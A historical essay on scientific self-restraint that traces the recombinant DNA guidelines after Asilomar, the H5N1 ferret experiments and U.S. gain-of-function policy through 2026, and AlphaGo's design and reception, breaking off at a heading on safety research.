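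The group later published a successful insulin experiment in *Science* and reported using a different, certified plasmid. Some people doubted this account because the researchers had finished only three weeks after the NIH certified that plasmid. A writer who observed Boyer's laboratory during this period reported that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

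The original mistake is a weak sign of fading concern, since anyone can misread a new rule, but continuing for almost a month after discovering it is a much stronger sign. By then the work was commercially valuable, and several groups were racing to clone the human insulin gene. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded Genentech in April 1976.

The guidelines also changed how some researchers tried to make insulin. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one. Genentech instead paid chemists at City of Hope, a hospital in southern California, to build an artificial insulin gene. The strictest rules targeted unknown animal and viral genes that might come along with natural DNA, so they did not apply to the artificial gene. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Genentech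 and its partners produced insulin in bacteria in 1978. They obeyed the rules mainly to avoid delay, but the rules led them to a method that avoided the suspected hazard.

### Loosening the rules

The NIH's first major revision of its guidelines, in late 1978, exempted some experiments and lowered the required containment for many others. Officials cited new science, including the discovery of introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of humans and other complex organisms. Bacteria can't remove introns, so a natural human gene is unlikely to work properly inside them.

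Another revision, in 1980, moved most experiments with the K-12 strain to the lowest level of containment. In 1982 the NIH dropped the outright prohibitions, although the most worrying experiments still needed special approval. It kept the guidelines as a condition of funding and by 2010 had amended them nearly 30 times.

Researchers had meanwhile tested the danger by having volunteers swallow K-12 bacteria, which disappeared from the gut within days. In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a strain capable of causing an epidemic.

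In the most direct test, NIH scientists took DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumors, and cloned it in K-12 bacteria. They fed or injected mice with the bacteria, and the mice did not become infected with polyoma. Some forms of the joined DNA did infect mice when the scientists injected the DNA directly, but far less effectively than the virus itself. The scientists published their first results in March 1979.

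This was a good test because it gave the feared event every chance to happen, and infected mice would have seriously set back the whole field. But it covered only one virus in one weakened bacterium, and critics objected that it couldn't show whether other combinations were safe. The Falmouth conclusion was about epidemics and left open whether a strain might make a laboratory worker ill without spreading further.

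### Evidence, money and the threat of legislation

Evidence seems to have driven the loosening. The specialists at Falmouth knew more about gut infections than most molecular biologists and had less to gain from cloning genes. The NIH also kept special controls longest for toxin genes and dangerous pathogens, where the hazard was best established. Officials who only wanted to relieve researchers of a burden would have had less reason to keep those controls.

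The NIH first revised its guidelines a few months before the polyoma results appeared in print, and it soon exempted many experiments that nobody had tested individually. Some scientists had also changed their minds without new data. Watson, for example, turned against the halt within months, well before the main risk experiments, and later called it "a silly emotional response".

Commercial interest grew throughout this period. Yi argues that campaigns for deregulation and private ownership gained strength from the mid-1970s and helped relax the guidelines. Berg believed that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban. But Genentech had already found a way around the strictest rules, which were slowing its rivals, so looser rules would have helped those rivals more than Genentech.

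The threat of legislation at first gave scientists a reason to accept strict rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings on a laboratory planned at Harvard and imposed a three-month halt. It then appointed a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, and eventually wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. One proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment, and another would have set up a national commission with a majority of nonscientists.

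The organizers of Asilomar opposed such laws. Maxine Singer, who thought legislation would be inflexible, wrote in 1976, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". Berg spoke at hearings around the country and told a senator that the affair had become "nightmarish and disastrous". When a television interviewer asked him in March 1977 whether he regretted raising the alarm, he said it had been right at the time but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to choose again.

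No federal bill passed. The first large revision of the guidelines came in the same year that the push for legislation lost force, when scientists had less need to show Congress that they were regulating themselves strictly. This fits the prediction that restraint weakens when legislation fails. But the guidelines outlasted the bills, which suggests that fear of Congress was not their only support.

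Most likely, the evidence made it reasonable to loosen the rules, and commercial and political interests made scientists eager to do it quickly. Nobody can know whether officials would have resisted the same pressure if the mice had become infected.

### What remains

The halt ended on schedule, and most of the specific restrictions are gone, though people who lived through the episode still disagree about how much survives. In interviews for Grace's study, Berg said that the guidelines for general recombinant DNA work had "withered away" except for very extreme cases, while George Church, a Harvard geneticist, said that every recombinant DNA experiment still had to go through the national advisory committee. Berg was closer to the truth, because by then the committee dealt mainly with gene therapy, in which doctors put genes into patients, and many routine experiments were exempt from the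 guidelines.

In 2019, the NIH ended the committee's review of individual gene therapy trials. It renamed the committee and broadened its role to advising on emerging technologies. The Food and Drug Administration still reviews the trials.

The *institutional biosafety committee* has lasted longer. Every institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research must have one, with at least five members, two of whom have no other connection to the institution. Depending on the risk, researchers may need its approval before they start an experiment, or may only have to notify it when they start. Since June 2025, institutions have had to publish their committees' minutes. The committees remain the main legacy of the guidelines in 2026, although the NIH began a wider overhaul of biosafety policy in 2025.

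By the five-year test, the researchers' alarm produced a lasting change. A biologist starting a project in 2026 may have to fill in a form because of a worry that most biologists gave up decades ago, which supports the prediction that routines outlast the feelings that produced them. However, each institution appoints and pays for the committee that oversees its own scientists, an arrangement that worked badly at NASA. The NIH's power to withhold grants provides some outside pressure, but the committees' fifty years of meetings are not evidence of how often they stop risky experiments.

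Scheffler (2025), a historian at MIT, argues that local regulation of recombinant DNA around Boston also helped the biotechnology industry operate there, an effect few people expected in 1976. Clear rules can help a company by establishing what its neighbors will allow. In this case restraint and growth supported each other, so the industry's growth is poor evidence that restraint had failed.

### Would the precautions have worked?

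The dangers that scientists feared from recombinant DNA turned out to be close to nonexistent, so their precautions probably prevented no disaster. Grace's study therefore complicates the usual story that they foresaw a danger and prevented it. Scientists still disagree about whether they should have known this in 1975. Berg defended the decision, saying that he and his colleagues had no data and sensibly chose to be careful. Even a small chance of an epidemic can justify a seven-month delay.

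It is harder to say what would have happened if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria were hardier than people believed. Their designers had removed genes for making certain nutrients, assuming the bacteria would starve outside the laboratory. Church and colleagues later found that these strains could live on nutrients from ordinary *E. coli* that had burst, which could happen in a sewer or a human gut.

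Grace also points out that the value of containment depends on how much harm an escape would do. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month and new precautions halve that rate. If each escape causes a brief stomachache, the precautions remove half the problem. If a single escape would devastate civilization, they only delay the disaster by about a month.

The greatest uncertainty is whether the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field. They were willing to rule out a few experiments, but many wanted to get back to work and some believed nobody should ever restrict science. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack admitted he would probably have explained away his concerns if the experiment had been his own. This bias is a good reason to let outsiders judge the risks, and it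 helps explain why the first objection came from outside Berg's laboratory.

Grace finds two clearer benefits. Asilomar improved everyday laboratory safety when many newcomers had never learned to handle microbes, and it helped scientists keep the public's trust. When MIRI released the study, it noted that nobody had independently checked the conclusions.

### What the organizers left off the agenda

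Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies science and democracy, is more critical of that trust. His *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. Self-governance may win them public acceptance for a while, but he argues that it has produced "reactive distrust" in the long run. Yi places Hurlbut's earlier work among criticisms that Asilomar's organizers treated the matter as a technical problem and excluded wider ethical and social questions.

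The record supports much of this criticism. Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding human genetic engineering and military use of the technique from discussion. The planners considered inviting Signer, Mertz's former teacher, but decided against it after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. Commerce was not formally excluded, but Cohen refused to discuss the patent application when a colleague asked about it. Capron told the scientists, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments".

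The Asilomar meeting largely neglected weapons, which turned out to be a serious omission. Cobb reports that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons program, and that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved. One working group did call for an international treaty banning the use of altered microbes as weapons. After the meeting, Baltimore asked the US arms control agency whether the existing Biological Weapons Convention covered such work.

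The organizers defended their narrow agenda on practical grounds. Berg said they had no control over germ warfare and needed to concentrate on the immediate problem. Baltimore said scientists were well aware of the ethical questions but felt unqualified to answer them for everyone else. Both thought the meeting succeeded because it dealt with questions that scientific evidence could help settle. Berg added that the presence of many journalists kept the meeting from looking like a secret deal.

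This defense is reasonable for weapons and human genetic engineering, which a four-day meeting of biologists could not have settled, but it works less well for commerce. The patent was directly relevant to whether the people judging the risk could profit from the answer, and participants could have weighed one another's arguments better if they had known about it.

The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 offers a rough test of the broader approach. Its organizers brought together about 300 people, including activists, social scientists and members of Indigenous groups, to discuss subjects from biological weapons to the ownership of biotechnology. According to Cobb, who took part, they produced 27 statements, each of which needed the support of only 10 percent of those present. The organizers raised gain-of-function research, which had led virologists to halt their own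 work on bird flu in 2012, but the participants barely discussed it. The meeting included people and questions that the 1975 meeting had shut out, but it did not produce a common set of rules. Unlike those in 2025, the participants in 1975 were also under pressure to agree, because some of their own experiments could not resume until they did.

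## Long-run history: the 2011 bird flu experiments

When the virologists halted their own work on bird flu in 2012, they already had the result that caused the dispute. In 2011 two laboratories separately altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Flu researchers use ferrets because viruses that spread easily between them often do so between people.

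H5N1 had destroyed chicken flocks across Asia but rarely spread from person to person. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) reports only about 600 confirmed human cases, nearly 60 percent of them fatal. The virus had not become easily transmissible among people in about 15 years, so there was reason to hope it never would. The ferret experiments weakened that hope. A virus that spread like winter flu and was even a fraction as deadly as H5N1 could kill millions.

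Both teams were doing what their funders wanted. A branch of the NIH paid for both projects. NIH spending on flu research rose from $196 million in 2006 to $261 million in 2007, as officials worried that bird flu might adapt to people. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* adds that the projects fitted the research agendas of an NIH expert panel and the World Health Organization (WHO).

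Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the United States had no general policy on research that might create a pandemic virus. In 2007 a federal advisory board had proposed a review process for *dual-use research*, whose results could be used for both good and harm. The government did not adopt one until 2012, after the ferret experiments became a public controversy.

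### What frightened Fouchier

Fouchier presented his result at a flu conference in Malta on September 12, 2011. The conference newspaper quoted him as saying that the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu and that this was "very bad news, indeed". Another reporter heard him call the decisive experiment "really, really stupid". In November he told *Science* that his team had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

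In that same interview, however, Fouchier explained that he wanted to publish his methods because he was worried about nature at least as much as about his laboratory. That month he said in a press release that the same change "could also take place in a natural setting". If so, the experiments could identify the changes that health officials needed to look for in wild viruses. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes such surveillance as the aim of both laboratories. Fouchier's fear therefore gave him a reason to continue, whereas Paul Berg had a reason to stop in 1971 because he feared what might escape from his own laboratory.

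Fouchier soon sounded calmer. He told AFP on December 21 that "the threat to bio-security is not as big as everybody thinks" (*Killer flu virus threat over-hyped*, 2011). He argued that only a large, highly skilled team with special facilities could recreate the virus. At a public meeting in Washington on February 29, 2012, he also played down the virus itself, saying that it "does not spread yet like a pandemic or seasonal influenza virus". It had spread through the air to three of four ferrets in a neighboring cage, and those ferrets had not become severely ill. Very high doses placed in the lungs did kill ferrets.

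This contradicted what reporters had heard in Malta, and Fouchier did not respond when *Science* asked him about the discrepancy. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH branch that had funded the work, said that the new account was mainly a clearer explanation of old data. If Fauci was right, new evidence cannot explain much of Fouchier's change of tone.

Sandman (2012) offers a less charitable explanation in *Science versus Spin*. He had worked with government agencies on flu communication for more than a decade, and he infers that Fouchier first wanted to attract interest in his study and later wanted to calm people who might restrict it. Neither Fouchier nor his medical center had publicly disputed a January ABC News report that all 40 exposed ferrets had died. The center's website also claimed that bird flu spread more easily among humans than previously thought, which nobody had shown. Sandman's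 wife and colleague, Jody Lanard, asked Fouchier and the press office in January to correct the claim, but it stayed on the website until around the time the paper appeared in June.

Sandman dates the change of message to February, but in the AFP interview Fouchier was already offering reassurance in December, when the journals were deciding whether to publish his methods in full. That timing fits Sandman's theory. But a virus can be both extremely dangerous and hard to copy, so the December remarks, unlike the February remarks, did not contradict the earlier ones.

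Kawaoka sounded less alarmed. In January 2012 he stressed in *Nature* that ferrets survived infection with his virus, and that it posed no greater danger than the 2009 pandemic flu, which had been fairly mild.

### The call to withhold details

In October 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to examine the two papers the teams had submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. The board, which included scientists, veterinarians and security experts, could give advice but had no legal power over the journals. In December it recommended publishing the papers without certain details that people "with malevolent intent" could use. Members also questioned whether the laboratories should have used stronger containment.

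Much of the lasting alarm came from the board and other scientists outside the two teams. In Science News' *Designer Flu*, Michael Osterholm, a board member who directed an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, compared influenza to "having one screen door on your submarine". He thought health officials could quickly control an escape of smallpox or SARS, but not of a pandemic flu virus. Another member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, worried that the altered virus might exchange genes with others and said "we have no idea what will come out". Newspapers increased the pressure, and the *New York Times* called the altered virus a "doomsday virus".

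Some of this was alarm from insiders, because several board members were microbiologists. But many flu researchers were angrier about the recommendation than about the experiments. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of approved, publicly funded research after scientists had submitted them.

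Even some critics of the research doubted that withholding would work. "This horse is out of the barn," Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Scientific American, pointing out that many flu scientists had already seen the results. The researchers and journals agreed to follow the board's advice anyway.

According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair said that it did not mean to keep the information from anyone with a legitimate need for it. That would have required someone to decide who qualified and how to send them the details securely. In February 2012, WHO brought together a group of mainly flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The group concluded that withholding details made neither scientific nor practical sense.

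In March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to do the same for Fouchier's. Weeks earlier, *Science* had contacted seven of the 23 members, and all seven said Fouchier's clarifications had not changed their views at first sight. The revisions may have persuaded some members, but Sandman says they also voted under considerable pressure. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board's original recommendation had delayed publication by several months and established no way of sharing sensitive results selectively.

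Sandman also noticed that experts' answers to unrelated factual questions matched their positions on publication. Supporters tended to doubt that ferrets were a reliable guide to human infection and to believe that many mild human cases of H5N1 had gone uncounted, which would make the official death rate too high. Opponents tended to trust both the ferret studies and the official death rate. The two sides also disagreed about whether a laboratory had released the flu strain that reappeared in 1977 after vanishing in the 1950s. People weighing the evidence on each question impartially should have held more mixed views. The flu researchers' confidence and their opponents' alarm are therefore both weak evidence of how large the danger was.

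### The year-long halt

In January 2012, while the board's original advice still stood, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium. They agreed to stop research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and to stop experiments with live viruses that could already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research could continue.

The signatories defended the research even as they paused it. They said they needed time "to explain the public-health benefits of this work", to describe their safety measures and to let governments review their policies. In 1974 the recombinant DNA researchers had asked colleagues to wait until someone evaluated the hazards, whereas the flu researchers already believed their work was worth the risk and mainly wanted time to convince other people.

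Some virologists thought even this halt was too much. *End of moratorium on influenza H5N1 research*, a virologist's post on virology.ws, called it "ill-conceived", a gesture to quiet public concern that had achieved little except to delay important research.

The 60-day pause lasted a year because the researchers waited for governments to review their rules. Fouchier had presented his reassuring ferret results by the end of February, and the board had withdrawn its objection by the end of March. If the researchers had been waiting only for those results or the board's approval, they could have resumed in the spring.

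On January 23, 2013, the 39 original signatories and one more scientist declared the moratorium over, saying its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), from the news service of Osterholm's center, CIDRAP, reports that the researchers thought the Netherlands, China and, in principle, the rest of the European Union were ready. Canada allowed the work only at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment. Japan and the United States had not finished their reviews.

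Ebright called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently compared the risks with the benefits. He complained that hand-picked panelists, including people who did or funded the research, had dominated the official meetings. *Nature*, which had published one of the papers, agreed in an editorial that there was still no independent assessment. It said the halt had led to closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of safety measures.

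The researchers argued that a dangerous virus might emerge in nature anyway, so the benefits of studying one outweighed the risks. They expected the work to show which changes to look for in wild viruses and to help scientists test vaccines and antiviral drugs. They also thought biosafety level 3 laboratories with substantial extra precautions were safe enough. But the possibility of a natural pandemic justifies the experiments only if they make that pandemic less likely or less deadly by enough to outweigh the risk of an accident. Critics doubted that the practical benefit was that large.

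Osterholm fell between the two camps. He supported the research and trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka, but he feared that less careful laboratories would copy it once they had the details. "All we have to do is be wrong once," he said. The risk grows with the number of laboratories. If each had a hypothetical 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape every year, one laboratory would have about a 1 percent chance of an escape over ten years, but thirty would have a 26 percent chance of at least one. The danger would be greater still if the new laboratories had weaker safety measures.

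### Who went back to work

Fouchier expected to resume some experiments within weeks, but only those the NIH did not fund. Kawaoka said his work could not resume until American agencies had settled their rules.

Fouchier and Kawaoka had signed the same letter and both wanted to resume, so a difference in conviction does not explain why one could start sooner. Fouchier's laboratory is stronger evidence, because the same people could resume one part of their H5N1 research while another part had to wait for the funder. If fear of the virus had been holding them back, they would have had no reason to distinguish between experiments by funder.

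The case also counts against the prediction that builders stay worried longer than their colleagues because they saw the result for themselves. Here the colleagues stayed worried longer, and when the moratorium ended Osterholm said, "The concerns I had 6 months ago I still have today." The case counts, too, against the prediction that people who have warned publicly find it harder to resume. Fouchier had described his own virus in frightening terms, yet he was among the first to announce a return to work.

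Richard Webby, a flu researcher in Memphis who had also signed, said the biggest lesson was that scientists needed to discuss the importance of such research earlier. "That's our job, to highlight the benefits," he said.

In early 2013 Chinese authorities reported deaths from H7N9, another bird flu virus that did not pass easily between people. That August, Fouchier, Kawaoka and colleagues published plans for similar gain-of-function experiments on H7N9. This time they announced the experiments before doing them, a real change in practice, but they had not changed their minds about whether to do this kind of research.

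### The first federal rules

The American rules began to change during the moratorium, when the government adopted a policy on dual-use research in March 2012. Agencies now had to review federally funded work that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins and might produce any of seven worrying effects. The pathogens included H5N1 and the effects included greater transmissibility, so Epstein concludes that the policy would have covered the ferret experiments if it had existed when the researchers first proposed them. But the policy set no higher standard for experiments that might start a pandemic than for those that threatened much less harm.

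In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, set stricter conditions for experiments expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. It would fund such an experiment only if:

- the virus could arise through natural evolution
- the research addressed an important public health question
- no safer method could answer that question
- the laboratory could manage the risk of accidents
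- the laboratory could manage the risk of theft or misuse
- the researchers expected to share the results widely
- the funding arrangement allowed proper oversight.

Officials above the funding agency also had to approve the project. They could block it, but their approval did not oblige the agency to pay for it.

Epstein considers the most important requirement to be that the virus could arise naturally. If a virus would almost certainly never evolve in nature, studying it does little to prepare for a natural outbreak, and the laboratory that makes it becomes the most likely source of a pandemic. Under this requirement, the virologists had to show that their own argument held for each experiment. In August 2013 the department extended these conditions to H7N9.

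Laboratory safety rules also tightened. The NIH committee that the recombinant DNA researchers had asked for in 1974 recommended extra precautions for H5N1 gain-of-function work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security*. Under its recommendations, nobody would work alone, laboratories would store staff blood samples and provide an H5N1 vaccine, and workers would avoid susceptible birds for five days after handling the virus. The committee decided against requiring biosafety level 4, partly because few laboratories met that standard and the requirement would have slowed the research.

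### Accidents and the 2014 funding pause

In 2014 the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported a series of safety failures. Workers had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated. Staff found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier. In another laboratory, H5N1 had contaminated samples of a much milder bird flu virus.

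These failures happened at leading government laboratories, which should have had some of the best procedures in the country. They therefore weakened the case that good containment made it safe to alter viruses to be more dangerous, even though none of the failures involved such viruses.

The Cambridge Working Group urged researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively assessed the risks, benefits and safer alternatives. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that the work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. It added that the risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately because research often has unexpected results. Fouchier and Kawaoka both joined Scientists for Science, so the accidents do not seem to have shaken their basic confidence in the research.

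On October 17, 2014, the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Agency heads could exempt a project only if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

The pause led to the formal comparison of risks and benefits that Ebright and *Nature* had called for. Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, delivered it in April 2016, more than three years after the researchers ended their own moratorium. The National Academies held two public symposia, and the biosecurity board recommended oversight measures in May 2016.

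In January 2017 the White House told federal agencies how to design new reviews. The health department adopted its system that December, ending the pause. The new system kept the 2013 requirement that officials above the funding agency review certain proposals, but extended it from two bird flu viruses to potential pandemic pathogens in general. Federally funded experiments of this kind resumed in 2019, after the department had approved proposals from Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories.

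The results of the five-year test therefore differ for the researchers and the government. By January 2017, the moratorium that the virologists had announced five years earlier had been over for four years. The government's funding pause was still in force, although it had begun for a different reason.

### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the government combined its policies on dual-use research and dangerous pathogens. The new policy required the benefits of an experiment to justify its pandemic risk, but Epstein points out that it dropped the requirement that the pathogen be one that could arise naturally. Like the earlier policies, it applied only to federally funded research.

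The 2024 policy did not last long. On May 5, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later, the NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work, and its *Implementation Update* stated that the order replaced the agency's version of the 2024 policy. In June, the NIH began ending support for such research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspending other projects.

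The agency suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group, which follows tuberculosis research. An NIH official flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Some of the suspended projects studied antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics note that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so many of these projects had little to do with the fear of a fast-moving pandemic.

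Officials went further in July 2026 with a policy that bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it infects and helping it resist treatment. The ban would almost certainly apply to the 2011 experiments. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit prohibition.

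Researchers must declare in writing whether each proposal could fall under the policy. A new independent body will review possible cases and may check up to a quarter of the declarations that a proposal falls outside the policy. Violators may lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the vague wording would make the rules harder to follow. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believed its purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology also objected. Its chief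 strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work.

The policy gave agencies until mid-November to explain how they would apply it. In the meantime, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold. Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, with entries up to November 16, still showed NIH's guidance as pending.

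### Conviction or conditions

Since 2012 researchers or officials have stopped gain-of-function work on a large scale three times:

| | 2012 moratorium | 2014 funding pause | 2025 suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | 39 flu researchers | The White House | President Trump |
| What stopped | Work leading to H5N1 that spreads more easily among mammals | Federal funding to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | Federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research |
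| How long it lasted | One year | About three years | 19 months by December 2026, and continuing |
| What ended it | Signatories decided that enough countries had reviewed their rules | The health department adopted a new review system | Still in force |

The researchers' moratorium was the shortest, but it applied in places where American officials had little control, because its signatories came from China, Japan, Canada and several European countries as well as the United States. No government forced them to extend it from two months to a year, so they were willing to accept some delay. Their statements suggest that they did so to win over the public and governments, and that their opinion of the research changed little.

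Funders' conditions changed what researchers could do, regardless of what they believed. Such conditions are therefore more dependable than alarm, but they can also stop work that alarmed almost nobody, as the tuberculosis suspensions show. Officials can also replace them quickly. At the NIH, the executive order overrode the 2024 policy a year after the government issued it.

Federal conditions also have a gap for work funded by other sources, so in 2013 the part of Fouchier's planned work without NIH money could go ahead first. The 2026 policy narrows this gap by requiring institutions that receive federal life sciences money to look for dangerous gain-of-function work funded by others and report it every year. But the prohibition still covers only federal funding, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such research by American organizations would require further legislation.

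## A demonstration without a halt: AlphaGo

AI researchers worked under no comparable federal conditions in October 2015, when the program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional player and the European champion, in all five formal games of the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, then one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo, published its methods and went on to build stronger programs.

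### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A Go player has about 200 possible moves at each turn, so no computer can follow every line of play to the end. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, judged positions by rules that people had written by hand. DeepMind instead trained two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Its co-founder, Demis Hassabis (2016), explained them in an Oxford lecture two weeks before the match in Seoul.

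The *policy network* learned which moves are plausible. It first trained on games between human experts, then improved by playing millions of games against itself, until it could beat its original version 80 percent of the time. The improved network then played another 30 million games. The team used one position from each game, along with the game's final result, to train a *value network*, which estimates who is winning.

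To choose a move, AlphaGo repeated four steps:

1. It followed a promising line of play until it reached a position it had not yet examined.
2. The policy network suggested a few likely next moves.
3. The value network estimated who was winning, and if there was time the program also played quick games from that position to the end.
4. The program combined these estimates and used them to update its rating of the moves that led there.

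When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the best rating. The policy network reduced the number of moves it had to consider, and the value network reduced how far ahead it had to look. Most of this was familiar to specialists. Dean (2026), who teaches the subject at Cornell, calls the parts "fairly standard pieces" in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*.

### How big was the jump?

*Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) quotes Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, as saying, "We did not expect this to happen so soon." Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, said many experts had thought Go would take at least another decade. The result also surprised DeepMind. Hassabis said the team had hoped to win at least one game against Fan.

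Lee was a much harder opponent than Fan. On DeepMind's rating scale, Fan was rated about 2,900 and AlphaGo about 3,100 in October. Hassabis put Lee at least 600 points above Fan, which would place him roughly 400 points or more above AlphaGo. A player 400 points behind has about a 1 in 11 chance of winning a game, so the October version would probably have lost the match. Five months later, AlphaGo beat Lee in four games out of five. In the second game it played move 37, which its engineers estimated a human would have chosen only once in 10,000 times.

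Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued between the two matches that the jump was smaller than it looked. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program was known to have used. Changing only the hardware moved AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200, an amateur's level, to well above 3,000. DeepMind had also put 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two people working on Go. Rival programs had already been improving quickly by adding neural networks. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years.

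Brundage still thought the result impressive, but said people should be at least slightly less surprised by it. His argument makes AlphaGo's new ideas look less important, but it doesn't make AI look safer. If extra hardware can take a program from amateur to professional level, a wealthy company's program might cross the whole range of human ability in one step. Brundage suggested that this could have happened in Go if someone had started the project ten or twenty years later.

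### What the builders said and did

Hassabis raised the ethics of AI at the end of the Oxford lecture, saying that human-level AI was decades away but that "we should start the debate now". A few minutes earlier he had announced plans to use AlphaGo's components in health care, robotics and smart assistants. Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, said before the Seoul match that humanity would win whatever the outcome, according to the World Economic Forum's *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* (2016).

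The team does not seem to have found AlphaGo itself frightening. In a documentary about the match, one DeepMind engineer calls it "really a very, very simple program". This fits the idea that builders may be less frightened than outsiders because they know how a system works. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported that Hassabis spoke of difficult questions about "how to control these systems" at a screening of the film in March 2018, but he was talking about AI in general.

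DeepMind had published AlphaGo's design in *Nature* before the Seoul match. In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie of China, the top-ranked player. That October the company revealed AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that the computing for AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, more than for any earlier AI experiment. Its successor, AlphaZero, also mastered chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. OpenAI estimates that AlphaZero needed only an eighth as much computing to reach AlphaGo Zero's level.

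The clearest sign of restraint at DeepMind comes from Hodson's investigation *DeepMind and Google*, which drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous. Some researchers complained about needing layers of internal approval to submit a paper. But as Hodson describes it, DeepMind wanted to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI. The concern was the public's alarm rather than the company's own, and nothing in Hodson's account ties the approval process to AlphaGo.

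*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), written for the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match, is the company's own account of what the result changed. Hassabis wrote that he knew as soon as AlphaGo won that "the technology was ready" for scientific problems. DeepMind began with protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. Its AlphaFold 2 system solved the problem in 2020, and more than 3 million researchers now use the resulting database. Hassabis also credits AlphaGo's methods with later advances in mathematics and computer programming, and with some of the techniques in Gemini, Google's main AI model.

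The essay does not mention risk or safety, but that is weak evidence of what Hassabis feared, because companies write anniversary essays to celebrate. He told Axios (2025) that competition was making AI harder to keep safe, and in a video featured in ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) he explained why he worried about AI going rogue. The essay is better evidence of what he thinks DeepMind learned from AlphaGo, which was that its methods worked.

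DeepMind had planned to move into science even before AlphaGo. Its mission had long been to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, and in the lecture before the Seoul match Hassabis was already describing his dream of AI scientists. AlphaGo gave the company more confidence in that plan.

### Did AlphaGo lead to safety research?

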